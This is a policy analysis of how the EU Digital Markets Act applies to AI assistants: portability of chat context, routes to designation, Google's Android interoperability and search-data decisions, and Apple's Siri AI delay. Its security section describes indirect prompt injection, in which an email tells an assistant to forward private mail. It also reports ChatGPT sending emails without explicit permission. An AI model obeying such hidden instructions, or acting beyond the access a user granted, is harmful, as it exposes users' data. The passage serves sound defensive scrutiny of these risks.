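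Apple and Google have also developed a tool that moves data between iPhones and Android phones, including messages, photos, passwords and data from other companies' apps. They released a test version in December 2025, and in its April review the European Commission expected the full release during 2026. Another new Apple tool lets people move their Safari history, bookmarks and passwords to any other browser on the device. Both tools mainly help people switching products, whereas Alphabet's and Meta's recurring transfers also help people who use two at once.

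Few people seem to use the interfaces so far. The European Commission calls the impact "already tangible", reporting that "thousands of end users" download their data with gatekeepers' tools and that around 40 authorised third parties have connected to the interfaces. A service normally needs at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to be designated, so even many thousands would be a tiny share. The Commission doesn't break the user figure down by platform or count how many people then moved to a competitor. The number of connected companies is more informative, because one successful company could bring in many users, but 40 is still modest two years after the duty took effect.

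Some of the obstacles may be temporary. The Commission plans to publicise the tools more widely, and respondents to its consultation asked for clearer guidance and better-designed choices. In a report on its work with data recipients, the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI, 2026) observes that ordinary users care less about portability itself than about what they can do with it. In a later collection of case studies, DTI (2026) notes that for many years people mostly thought of portability as using the same data in the same way somewhere else. AI assistants offer a different use, because they can interpret a search history or a list of purchases without being a search engine or a shop.

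### Platform data as context for an assistant

Fabric, one of the companies connected to the gatekeepers' interfaces, is built around this use. According to the European Commission, it lets people import their data from large platforms, turns the data into "meaningful context" and shares selected parts with apps, services and AI agents. A person could, for example, tell an assistant that they have been looking for a used bicycle without sharing their complete search history. Article 6(9) doesn't require gatekeepers to provide inferred data, but Fabric derives its own description of the user from the activity record it receives, which reduces the effect of that exclusion.

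A new assistant can use such a description in place of some of the context that a competitor has gathered over months of conversation. The description can also reduce an advantage of gatekeepers that run their own assistants. Under Article 6(9), a rival of Google's Gemini can obtain records of a user's activity on YouTube and Google Search with the user's permission. The rival can't obtain everything Gemini may use, because Gmail and Google Photos are not designated services.

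This doesn't help users get their data out of a rival assistant they want to leave. Someone who has told an assistant about their family, health and work can't recover those conversations from a search engine. Transfers under the DMA may also go in only one direction, because a company that receives data has no duty under Article 6(9) to export its own unless it is a gatekeeper. The recipient must still answer ordinary portability requests under the GDPR. DTI would prefer transfers to be reciprocal, so that users can move data out of any service that takes data in, but concedes that the DMA may not be the right law for this.

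Fabric is an example of what the duty makes possible, but it is not evidence of the duty's effect. The Commission gives no figures for how many people use the service or how much the added context improves an assistant's answers.

### How far gatekeepers may check recipients

Article 6(9) doesn't specify how a gatekeeper should tell whether a company asking for someone's search history offers a useful assistant or is a fraud. DTI's *Supporting effective portability under the DMA* (2024) pointed this out soon after the duty took effect. Tech Policy Press' *Building Trust for Data Portability Within the DMA Framework* argues that, now that the technology exists, the main obstacle to adoption is the difficulty of establishing trust between the parties.

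The draft from the Commission and the EDPB would allow only limited checks. A gatekeeper may ask who the recipient is and whether the data will leave the European Economic Area for a country without adequate protection, and it must verify that the user has authorised the transfer. It should not refuse a recipient because of the recipient's plans for the data. It also should not ask whether the recipient has broken the GDPR or suffered a security breach, or require the recipient to meet particular security standards after the transfer. The Commission and the EDPB reason that a past violation doesn't necessarily predict a future one, and that the recipient is responsible for its own compliance.

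The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that applies economics to technology policy, considers this dangerously weak. Its comments on the draft describe a hypothetical app that offers to make a video from a person's old photos. The person is already signed in to a social network, sees a permission screen with the network's branding and clicks "Allow". The criminals who own the app now have years of private messages and pictures, and continuous access also gives them every new one. Security experts call this consent phishing, because the victim grants access voluntarily and the attacker needs no password. If the victim later withdraws permission, the criminals keep everything they have already copied.

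ICLE argues that gatekeepers are best placed to prevent such theft, since a data protection authority can act only afterward and its fines won't deter criminals or foreign intelligence services. It also finds the draft inconsistent. Article 6(11) separately requires gatekeepers to share search data with competing search engines, and for those transfers the draft contemplates contracts that restrict the recipient, monitoring by the gatekeeper and a right to stop the transfer after a breach. The search data must be anonymous, whereas the messages and photos in a personal transfer identify people directly.

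The inconsistency is the most persuasive part of this criticism. A user's choice to make a personal transfer may justify fewer restrictions on its purpose, but it doesn't explain why a gatekeeper should ignore a recipient's record of stealing data. ICLE's claim that the draft forbids gatekeepers to warn users about risks is weaker. The draft calls for neutral wording and rules out nudging, but it also requires warnings about other people's data and about transfers to countries without adequate protection. A factual statement that an app will receive all private messages should therefore be allowed. The draft is less clear about whether a gatekeeper may verify the identity a recipient gives, which the final version could easily settle.

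But gatekeepers also have a commercial reason to be strict. The companies that ask them for data may become competitors, and a gatekeeper can discourage a transfer with a long questionnaire or an alarming warning without openly refusing it. In its April 2026 review, the European Commission wrote that the joint guidelines should help stop gatekeepers from using "fallacious privacy and security arguments" to avoid compliance. Some respondents to its consultation also complained of purely formal compliance and manipulative design. The Commission doesn't identify a gatekeeper that has misused privacy in this way, so its remark is stronger evidence of its concern than of how often such misuse happens.

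Apple's form asks applicants about their intended use of the data. The answer can help expose a fraudulent applicant, but it also reveals what a potential competitor is planning, so the boundary is difficult to draw. If the final guidelines follow the draft, Apple could not reject a company because of its answer and might have to drop the question, since the draft permits questions only about identity and transfers abroad.

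An independent check could reduce this conflict of interest. *Data Sharing Obligations Under the DMA* (2024), by the think tank Centre for Information Policy Leadership, recommends codes of conduct with minimum security standards for recipients. The Data Transfer Initiative has built a Data Trust Registry, announced in October 2025, that assesses companies that want to receive personal data (DTI, 2025). It verifies who they are, where they are based, how they protect data, what they tell users and how they obtain permission. A company could then show the result to several gatekeepers instead of going through a separate examination at each.

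The registry is growing but still small. DTI had aimed for at least ten companies and one platform that would use the registry's results when deciding on access. By April 2026, it had reached the second goal and "far surpassed" the first, and in October it reported a "steady stream" of new applications. The registry's independence is limited because DTI's partners include technology companies whose platforms hold the data. The draft guidelines could also restrict the registry's role. Under them, gatekeepers should not impose security standards on what a recipient does after a transfer, so they probably couldn't require recipients to be assessed against such standards. They could still offer a faster route to access for companies that volunteer for assessment, which would help honest recipients but leave gatekeepers with the same limited checks on everyone else.

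## Whether an AI assistant can be brought under the Digital Markets Act

The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists 23 designated services, none of which is an AI assistant. The DMA's portability duty therefore covers a person's Google searches but not their ChatGPT conversations. An assistant could still come under the DMA as a virtual assistant, a search engine or part of a service already on the list. Lawmakers could also add a new category for it.

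### How designation works

The DMA lists ten types of core platform service, and the Commission can't designate a service that fits none of them. The provider must also have a significant impact on the EU market, offer a service that is "an important gateway for business users to reach end users", and have an entrenched and durable position or be about to gain one. The Commission presumes that a provider meets these three requirements if it reaches certain thresholds.

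| Requirement | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Significant impact | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; the same service in at least three member states |
| Important gateway | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| Entrenched and durable position | Both user numbers in each of the last three financial years |

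The number of business users can determine whether the Digital Markets Act covers a service. Meta removed business sellers from Facebook Marketplace and asked the Commission to take it off the list of designated services. The Commission did so in April 2025, after finding that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 active business users in 2024 (European Commission, *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925*, 2026). An assistant with 100 million users could also stay below the business-user threshold if few businesses used it to reach customers.

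A company that meets all the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months. The Commission then has 45 working days to designate it, and the duties apply six months later. With its notification, the company can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its service isn't a gateway despite meeting the thresholds. The Commission can reject weak arguments immediately. If the arguments "manifestly call into question" the presumption, the Commission can open an investigation, which it aims to finish within five months.

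Rebuttals often succeed. The European Commission had received 15 by April 2026, of which it accepted seven outright, rejected three and investigated five. It accepted that Gmail and Outlook.com were not important gateways, partly because email runs on open standards, and it reached the same conclusion about Apple Maps and Apple's advertising service in February 2026. An assistant's provider could argue that people use the assistant to get answers, not to find businesses. That argument weakens as assistants add shopping, other companies' apps and advertising.

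The Commission can also designate a company that does not meet the thresholds, after an investigation that it aims to complete within 12 months. It designated Apple's iPadOS this way in 2024 and opened similar investigations into two cloud services in 2025. In such cases, the Commission weighs factors such as the company's size, its advantages from data and the lock-in of its users, "including switching costs and behavioural bias". If stored context keeps people from leaving an assistant, that lock-in counts in favour of designating the assistant.

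### An assistant as a "virtual assistant"

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) defines a virtual assistant as software that "can process demands, tasks or questions", including written ones, and that on this basis "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". Every chatbot meets the first half of this definition, but whether it meets the second depends on what it can do. Writing a poem at the user's request doesn't give the user access to another service. An assistant meets the second half if it can carry out requests such as adding a concert to the user's calendar or dimming the lights.

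Many AI assistants now connect to email, calendars and other companies' apps, so on a literal reading they meet the Act's definition of a virtual assistant. The definition doesn't say how often the software must provide access to other services or whether this must be its main purpose. Reading it broadly would do little harm because the user thresholds already exclude small products, though a provider could object that almost any program with a text box and a few connections would then count as a virtual assistant.

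The words "other services" leave more room for dispute. The more plausible reading is that the assistant must do something with the other service, such as book a table through a restaurant app. If giving a link to a website were enough, every search engine would also be a virtual assistant, yet the DMA lists the two as separate types of service.

A virtual assistant's business users are the developers who offer their software through it. To meet the threshold, an assistant would need 10,000 such developers established in the EU in each of three years. This is hard for a young product to meet, even one with a very large audience. OpenAI's published EU figures give the number of people who use ChatGPT's search function but not the number of developers.

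According to the European Commission, no company had notified it of a virtual assistant that met the thresholds by the time of the April review. The makers of older voice assistants, such as Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri, had not done so either, though some respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted it to designate these assistants. The lack of notifications could mean that these products have too few users or developers, or that their makers interpret the definition narrowly. The Commission plans to assess further whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants.

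Of the DMA's existing categories, "virtual assistant" would do the most for portability. Under the DMA, anyone who engages with a virtual assistant "in any way", for instance by asking it a question, is a user. It would be hard to argue that ordinary conversations fall outside such use, so the portability duty should cover what the user types in them.

### An assistant as a search engine

The DMA takes its definition of a search engine from a 2019 regulation on online platforms. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate EU law on illegal content and other risks of online services, uses almost the same words. In the DSA version reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, a search engine lets users "perform searches of, in principle, all websites" on any subject and returns "results in any format". The DMA adds that a search result can be "a direct answer". A chatbot that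 looks up train strikes on the web and summarises what it finds fits this description well, but the same chatbot doesn't search any websites when it explains a poem from what its model learned in training.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the DSA, the first such designation of an AI chatbot (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It must assess and reduce risks, including those to minors, elections and public health. It must also undergo independent audits, publish a register of its advertisements and give approved researchers access to data.

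None of these duties lets users move their conversations to another assistant. The researchers' access is for studying risks to society. When the Commission signalled its decision in July 2026, some press reports named the DMA by mistake.

ChatGPT's designation as a search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) strengthens the case for treating it as one under the DMA, because the Commission would struggle to explain why nearly identical definitions mean different things in the two laws. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that a DMA designation "no longer looks far-fetched", but that it has to meet a heavier test. Under the DSA, 45 million monthly users are enough. The DMA also requires the service to be an important gateway for businesses to reach users, and the company to hold a durable position.

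An AI assistant would meet the business-user threshold more easily if it were classed as a search engine. The DMA counts businesses whose websites are in a search engine's index, and the index of any service that searches the open web should include far more than the required 10,000 from the EU. A company that relied on another firm's index could dispute whether those businesses count as its own users.

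A search engine designation might cover only part of the assistant. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the chat function does not necessarily search the web. In their view, the DSA decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and it remains open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) interprets the decision more narrowly, as covering ChatGPT's retrieval of information but not its conversation.

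The DMA's annex treats services that a company offers "in an integrated way" as distinct if they belong to different categories or if people use them for different purposes. The Commission could therefore list ChatGPT's search function alone, and the portability duty would then apply only to data from people's use of search. For example, a user could transfer their questions about train strikes, but perhaps not two years of conversations about their job.

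Users could reply that search and chat share one text box and one transcript, and that the model often controls whether a search runs. It would be strange if that determined which messages a person could export. This is a strong practical argument for treating the transcript as a whole, but the annex supports treating search and chat separately. The search route is therefore the easiest to establish for ChatGPT, but possibly the least useful against lock-in.

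### ChatGPT's user numbers and the three-year test

The DSA requires search engines to publish their average number of monthly EU users at least every six months, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. OpenAI has therefore published several figures for ChatGPT search. The first two appear in The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, the third in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, and the fourth in Search Engine Journal. The latest is on OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

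| Period | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| As of 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| Six months to 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| Six months to 30 September 2025 | About 120 million |
| Six months to 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| Six months to 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million |

If OpenAI's financial year is the calendar year, ChatGPT search fell far short of the threshold of 45 million end users in 2024 but met it in 2025. It averaged about 120 million users a month between April and September 2025, so its average for the full year would be about 60 million even if nobody had used it in the other six months. By the same calculation, the average for 2026 will be over 90 million. ChatGPT search will thus have met the threshold for two years by the end of 2026, and the three-year presumption could first apply after the end of 2027.

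OpenAI would then have until the end of February 2028 to notify the Commission. The Commission would designate the company by about May 2028, and the portability duty would apply by about November. Both dates would be later if a rebuttal led to an investigation. This timeline assumes that OpenAI also meets the other thresholds.

The calculation is approximate because OpenAI calculates the figures "solely" for the DSA. The DMA's method uses the average over the largest part of the financial year and lets a company leave out months with unusual peaks or drops. The difference in method is unlikely to matter for 2025 and 2026, when the numbers were far above the threshold.

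The result could be different if ChatGPT were treated as a virtual assistant, since the DMA would then count everyone who uses it, not just those who search. OpenAI's help page gives no figure for this larger group. If it already exceeded 45 million in 2024, its third year above that threshold would end in December 2026, and OpenAI would have to notify the Commission by the end of February 2027. ChatGPT would also need to have been a virtual assistant with 10,000 EU developers since 2024, which is doubtful.

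Some respondents to the European Commission's consultation asked for a period shorter than three years for services that grow as fast as AI platforms. The Commission replied that the thresholds are correct and that qualitative designation can deal with services they miss. When Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on 4 September 2026, a DMA designation of ChatGPT was still only a possibility. Because the duties start six months after designation, OpenAI can't have a DMA portability duty for ChatGPT before March 2027, even if the Commission has designated it since.

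### An assistant inside a designated service

Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own Gemini, Meta AI and Copilot, are already gatekeepers. The April list includes services in which people can use these assistants, such as Google Search, WhatsApp and Windows, but not the assistants themselves.

According to the European Commission, the DMA applies where AI is "an integral part" of a designated service. The clearest example is AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above Google's search results. The Commission holds Alphabet responsible for their compliance. A question typed into Google's search box is activity on Google Search whether the user gets links or a written answer, so it should be portable like any other search.

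Assistants that are only available through a designated service are harder to classify. Someone who asks Meta AI for a recipe inside WhatsApp could argue that they generated the data "in the context of the use" of WhatsApp, which is how the DMA describes portable data. Meta could answer that the Commission designated WhatsApp as a service for communication between people, and that under the annex an assistant with a different purpose is a distinct service even if both appear on the same screen. Meta's argument is closer to the text, but the user's argument better reflects how people experience the app and may appeal to a regulator that wants to stop gatekeepers from putting new products beyond the reach of the law.

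Agence Europe reported that a Commission source drew a similar distinction under the DSA, saying the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as the chatbot Grok is. This suggests that the Commission may treat a built-in assistant as part of the service around it. However, the remark concerned a different law, and the DMA's annex has a specific rule on integrated services.

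The argument is weaker still for an assistant that comes with a phone or computer. The DMA lists operating systems and virtual assistants as separate types, so installing Gemini on Android doesn't make it part of Android. A duty on the operating system can still help rival assistants. For example, Microsoft now lets users set the Copilot key on Windows keyboards to open a different AI service. This makes it easier to use a competitor, but it doesn't make the conversations stored in Copilot portable.

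If an assistant built into a designated service counts as part of that service, a chat with Meta AI in WhatsApp would be portable under the DMA, while one in Meta AI's own app would not. Designating the assistant itself would remove this difference. A gatekeeper must notify the Commission of any further core platform service that reaches the user thresholds, and the Commission can also investigate on its own initiative which services to add. It planned to review the gatekeeper status of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft in 2026, and the DMA requires such a review to check whether their lists of designated services need to change.

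### The lighter regime for emerging gatekeepers

Article 17(4) of the DMA is meant for companies that don't yet have an entrenched position but will foreseeably have one in the near future. After a qualitative investigation, the Commission can designate such a company as an emerging gatekeeper and impose some of the usual duties. These include portability for users under Article 6(9), data access for businesses under Article 6(10), interoperability, and a ban on making it unduly difficult to terminate a service. The Commission could not require an emerging gatekeeper to share search data with competitors or to ask for consent before combining personal data from several services.

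The regime seems well suited to AI assistants because it allows the European Commission to act before users have built up years of stored context, and to require portability without imposing the full set of rules on a young market. It would also suit an assistant with many users but too few developers to meet the thresholds. The Commission had never used the regime by April 2026, but said it considers the option when monitoring candidates for designation.

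If the Commission opened an investigation into ChatGPT in January 2027 and met its 12-month target, the duties would start around July 2028, only about four months earlier than under the three-year test for search.

The legal standard is also demanding. The Commission may impose only duties that are "appropriate and necessary" to prevent the company from gaining an entrenched position "by unfair means". A provider would argue that an assistant that remembers its users is a better product. The Commission could accept this and still argue that it is unfair to keep the memories from a competitor when the user wants to move them. It would then have to explain why existing GDPR rights and the provider's export tools are not enough, which would require evidence that users stay because of what they would lose by switching.

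### The 2026 review and a possible new category

The DMA entered into force in November 2022, the month in which OpenAI released ChatGPT, so lawmakers could not take the mass use of chatbots into account. As part of the first review of the DMA, the European Commission held a separate consultation on AI in 2025. It sorts the answers into three schools of thought.

Many respondents wanted strict enforcement of the existing rules, which they thought could address most problems with gatekeepers' AI. Their priorities were opening operating systems to rival assistants and giving rival AI services access to search data, and some asked for guidance on how the rules apply. The best argument for this approach is speed, because the Commission can designate a virtual assistant under the current text, whereas an amendment might take years. The Commission proposed the DMA in December 2020, and the first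 gatekeepers did not have to comply until March 2024.

Many respondents wanted to change the law. Some proposed a new type of core platform service for generative AI, which would include models and chatbots, and others wanted to extend the definition of a search engine. They argue that the old categories do not fit the new products. Under the current definitions, the Commission has to decide whether a chatbot searches the web or opens other apps. Lock-in can arise without either, for example when someone has discussed their health with an assistant for a year. A definition written for chatbots would cover that assistant directly and make disputes over hybrid services less important.

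A smaller group, which included gatekeepers and their affiliates, urged caution because AI services are new and compete strongly. ChatGPT's growth supports their argument. Its search function went from 11 million to 186 million monthly EU users in two years, although Google was already a gatekeeper for search, so an established company's data did not prevent a newcomer from attracting users. A duty designed around today's products might also fit the next generation badly. But the gatekeepers have an obvious interest in arguing for caution, and rapid growth shows only that people are willing to try a new assistant, not that they will leave one that has stored years of their context.

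The Commission's position is closest to the first school. It concluded that the DMA is "fit for purpose" and doesn't need amending for now, but promised to monitor AI as a priority. It will assess possible virtual assistants and consider whether to open an investigation under Article 19, the DMA's procedure for new services and practices.

Such an investigation can last up to 18 months and ends with a report. To add AI assistants as a new type of service, the Commission would then have to propose an amendment, which the European Parliament and the Council would have to adopt. The Commission can update existing duties more easily, through a delegated act that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. A delegated act can extend a duty to other types of data or other core platform services, but it can't add AI assistants to the list of core platform services.

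This limit affects a proposal from some respondents to extend the DMA's data-sharing duties to chatbots' chat history and AI models' parameters. If the Commission designated an assistant, Article 6(9) would already entitle users to the messages they had typed, so a new rule on chat history would add little for them. The rule would add more if it gave competitors access to many users' conversations at once, as the DMA already does with search data. That would help rivals improve their models, but it would not transfer one person's context to a new assistant. Long conversations about someone's family, work and health would also be much harder to anonymise than search data.

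## Access for rival assistants to phones and search data

An exported file can contain what an assistant has stored about its user, but not live context such as the email open on the screen or a meeting that a colleague just moved. On a phone, the operating system controls access to this context. According to the Android page of the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google's Gemini has almost exclusive use of the features for understanding a user's context and acting in other apps. About 60% of European mobile users have an Android device. Even if they moved every chat and memory from Gemini to a competitor, the new assistant would therefore be less capable than Gemini on the same phone.

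Two duties in the DMA address advantages of this kind, one covering operating system features (Article 6(7)) and the other search data (Article 6(11)). Both already bind Google through Android and Google Search, even though Gemini isn't designated.

### The two duties and the July 2026 decisions

Article 6(7) requires gatekeepers to give other companies free and effective interoperability with the operating system features that the gatekeepers' own products use. A gatekeeper may protect the integrity of its system, but only through "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" that it can justify (quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate*, 2026).

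Article 6(11) requires a gatekeeper with a search engine to share ranking, query, click and view data with competing search engines on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. These data show what people search for, which results they see and in what order, and which they choose. The gatekeeper must first anonymise searchers' personal data.

Neither article defines effective interoperability or adequate anonymisation for a particular product. The Commission can settle this in a specification decision, which sets binding measures for one gatekeeper. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announced two such decisions, addressed to Google on 16 July 2026. They impose no fines and don't find that Google broke the law, but the Commission could fine Google later for failing to carry out the measures.

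### The 11 Android features

| Feature | What a rival assistant may do | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press of the home button | Open when the user holds the button, and use the context on the screen | No |
| Wake word detection | Respond to its own spoken phrase, even when the display is off | No |
| Central access to app data | Search data that apps store on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
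| Context-aware intelligence | Use screen contents, location and similar signals to make suggestions unprompted | Yes |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Structured integration with apps | Ask other apps to perform tasks, such as sending a message or scheduling a meeting | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate apps in a separate virtual window by imitating the user | Yes |
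| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Google's on-device models | Use AI models already on the phone, for instance to summarise text | No |
| Its own on-device models | Install and run models under the same conditions as Google's | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Google must provide these features free of charge on all Android phones, including those from other manufacturers. It can't require users to make the rival their default assistant or go through needlessly complicated settings. If Google adds a function to one of the features, it must give rivals access at the same time as its own services. Without this rule, Google could give rivals all the listed features and still give Gemini better versions every year.

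Most of the measures are due with Android 18, the next major version, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest. Google has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once. The April draft had set deadlines in early 2027, according to Wolters Kluwer.

### Rescheduling a meeting before and after

Suppose a client emails to say they can't make Tuesday's meeting, and the user wants a rival assistant to find another time. Today the rival runs in a sandbox, a restricted area that separates an app from the rest of the phone, so the user has to open the rival's app, paste in the email, and copy the reply back into the email program. A rival connected to the user's email and calendar accounts can do more of this online, but it still lacks Gemini's access to the screen and to other apps on the phone.

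Once Google has carried out the measures, the user could say the rival assistant's wake word while reading the email and ask the assistant to move the meeting. It would read the message on the screen, look for a free hour in Google Calendar, change the appointment and send a reply through Gmail. If the client used a booking app without built-in functions for assistants, the assistant could open the app in a virtual window and fill in the form. The user would have to consent to this access, and other companies could decide which tasks in their apps to make available for structured integration.

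The DMA's data portability duty doesn't cover Gmail, but the Android decision lists Gmail and Calendar among the Google apps that rivals must be able to use through the operating system. A rival assistant could therefore work with a person's Gmail messages on an Android phone, even though the DMA gives no right to export them continuously.

### Who certifies an assistant

Google may reserve five features, including calendar access and screen automation, for assistants that meet objective privacy, security and integrity standards. Google or an approved independent certifier would assess each assistant within four weeks. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door* (Bologa, 2026) points out that Google's own services have to meet the same conditions.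 Users can waive certification for a particular assistant on their own phone.

Wolters Kluwer criticises certification, which the Commission added after the April draft, for leaving Google in control of who may compete with it. The five features matter most to a rival assistant, which can't match Gemini until it is certified. Some of the conditions for certification are vague, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and Google may suspend a certified assistant if Google has consistent evidence of seriously harmful practices. Outsiders will also see less of Google's compliance, because the final decision requires Google to supply public versions of fewer reports.

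In an earlier decision on Apple's iOS, the Commission had refused to let a gatekeeper choose which companies benefit from Article 6(7). Wolters Kluwer thinks the Commission most likely changed its position because it considers AI agents riskier than the connected devices in the Apple case. That would be a sensible distinction, since an AI agent can send emails or place orders by itself, unlike a pair of headphones. The four-week limit and the independent certifiers also make it harder for Google to delay a competitor, though much depends on the terms it publishes in February.

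### The dispute over security

Google's most detailed objections come from two members of its Android security team, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*. They warn of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an assistant reads. In the example above, the client's message could contain a line telling the assistant to forward the user's private emails. An assistant with access to Gmail could carry out that instruction, while one that only drafts text could do little with it.

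Kleidermacher and Liderman welcome certification but think it is too easy to avoid. Any app may request the microphone, camera and screen without it, and scammers could persuade people to waive it for the other features. The two also want Google to have the final say over assistants that outside certifiers approve, and think the measures conflict with the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law that requires manufacturers to design digital products securely. Twelve outside security specialists signed the post. Several work for companies that test or certify products and might gain business from stricter certification.

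Apple objected to the April draft, which did not yet include certification. In its consultation response, Apple (2026) argued that consent screens are a weak safeguard because people can't keep track of what several apps with lasting, overlapping permissions can do. It proposed a trusted agent within the operating system. A rival assistant would ask this agent to move a meeting, for example, and the agent would do so without giving the rival direct access to the data. This could limit the damage from a hijacked assistant. But the rival could do only what the gatekeeper's agent allowed, and it would learn less about the user than the gatekeeper's own assistant does.

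The Commission replies that users decide which assistants get access and that data protection and cybersecurity law still apply. Rivals may use the microphone and screen only under the same conditions of user consent and awareness that apply to Google. This partly answers the objection that apps would get "hidden background access", because the user would have to know about it. But, as Bologa argues, people may understand why an assistant needs to hear a conversation but be unable to judge whether its maker will keep the recording secure.

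Experts interviewed for CNN's *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU* (2026) agreed that opening phones to rival assistants could endanger security and privacy, but some doubted that privacy was Google's main reason for resisting. Google has a commercial interest in keeping rivals out, but that interest doesn't change the risk of prompt injection. Bologa therefore wants regulators to test both the gatekeepers' objections and the safeguards on the gatekeepers' own assistants.

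Bologa, writing on 4 December 2026, supports access for rivals but argues that it "should come with clear limits". Openness can improve privacy, because a competitor might collect less data or process it on the phone. But permission to read a calendar shouldn't leave an assistant free to act on what it finds. One researcher reported in *Nature* that ChatGPT had sent emails from their account without explicit permission after they told it to "continue". Bologa proposes that rivals seeking access and Gemini face the same tests, which would include a malicious meeting invitation, an attempt to send data to an unapproved service, and a calendar permission that the user has withdrawn.

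This is better than relying on consent or on Google's judgement alone, because Google could cite a failed test as a specific reason to refuse access and would find it hard to defend refusing an assistant that had passed. Google could include such tests in the terms due in February. They would not cover apps that use only the microphone, camera or screen, unless the Commission extends certification to those features. In July the Commission rejected Google's request to do so, but it left open the possibility of another request.

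Critics have also questioned the legal basis. ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026) argues that the Commission can't use a duty on Android to promote competition among AI services, because those services are distinct from Android. That objection is weak, since Article 6(7) exists to help services that are separate from the operating system. Apple argues more narrowly that the duty doesn't cover standalone software outside the operating system. Google could use Apple's argument to contest the required access to Gmail and Calendar, and whether it succeeds may depend on how closely those apps are tied to Android's own integration tools.

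### Apple's delay of Siri AI

The July decision binds only Google, but Article 6(7) also applies to Apple's iOS. In June 2026 Apple presented Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, but said the assistant wouldn't be available on iPhones or iPads in the EU. Apple (2026) blamed the regulators, saying the Commission had refused its offer to launch Siri AI while introducing its intermediary, Trusted System Agent, over 18 months.

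Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that nothing in the DMA prevents Apple from launching new products (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). He called the 18-month plan a request for an exemption, during which no other AI agent would have had an equal chance with iPhone users. The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. In both, Apple wanted to launch its own assistant before rivals had full access.

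Siri AI remains available in the EU on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, according to dig.watch's *Apple delays Siri AI rollout on iOS and iPadOS in EU*. The blog post *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* finds Apple's security argument less convincing because Siri AI is available on the Mac, which already gives other companies' software relatively free access. The law also explains the difference between the devices, since the Commission hasn't designated the Mac's operating system and Apple therefore has no duty under Article 6(7) to open it.

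In early October, Apple's new assistant was still unavailable on iPhones in the EU. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reported an estimate by Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman that the delay would last about another five months at best, which would mean a launch around March 2027. Gurman sees the delay as a way to put pressure on the Commission. Rival assistants haven't gained equivalent access to the phone in the meantime.

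### Search data for chatbots

Assistants that answer questions about current events need to find the right web pages, and data on past searches help them do it. Google Search has a market share of more than 90% in Europe, so no competitor can collect comparable data. According to the search page of the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the July decision is partly meant to stop this advantage from extending to Google's chatbots.

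Google had offered a dataset since March 2024, but there was little demand for it. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the dataset included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had entered exactly the same text in the previous 13 months, and that the data were on average four and a half months old on arrival. The Commission found that Google's method removed 90% to 100% of unique queries. Those are probably the most useful to a competitor, which can learn from its own users what people want from common searches such as "weather Paris".

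Under the decision, Google must share the queries with their language and device type, the links people saw, the position of each result and how people interacted with it. Recipients can get data as soon as seven days after a search, for up to five years.

The anonymisation works in three main steps. If someone in Lyon searches for a nearby dentist and then for their own full name, Google must first remove the account name, IP address and exact time, so that recipients can't readily link the two searches. It then deletes queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, which should remove the name unless it is famous. Finally, it makes details such as the location less precise until at least 1,000 users share the same location, device type and language, or else deletes the record. For 95% of users, the group sharing these details will have at least 29,000 members.

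Contracts are meant to reduce the remaining risk. Recipients must keep the data separate from other datasets and may not try to identify anyone. Independent auditors check recipients before they receive any data, again within six months, and then every year.

Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* objects that private searches would reach unfamiliar companies without adequate anonymisation and without users' knowledge or consent. The law requires searches to be anonymised before they are shared, so the lack of consent matters mainly if the anonymisation fails. Only attempts to re-identify people can show how well the anonymisation works. The Commission plans to review the measures every two years and can amend them earlier if independent testing finds a weakness.

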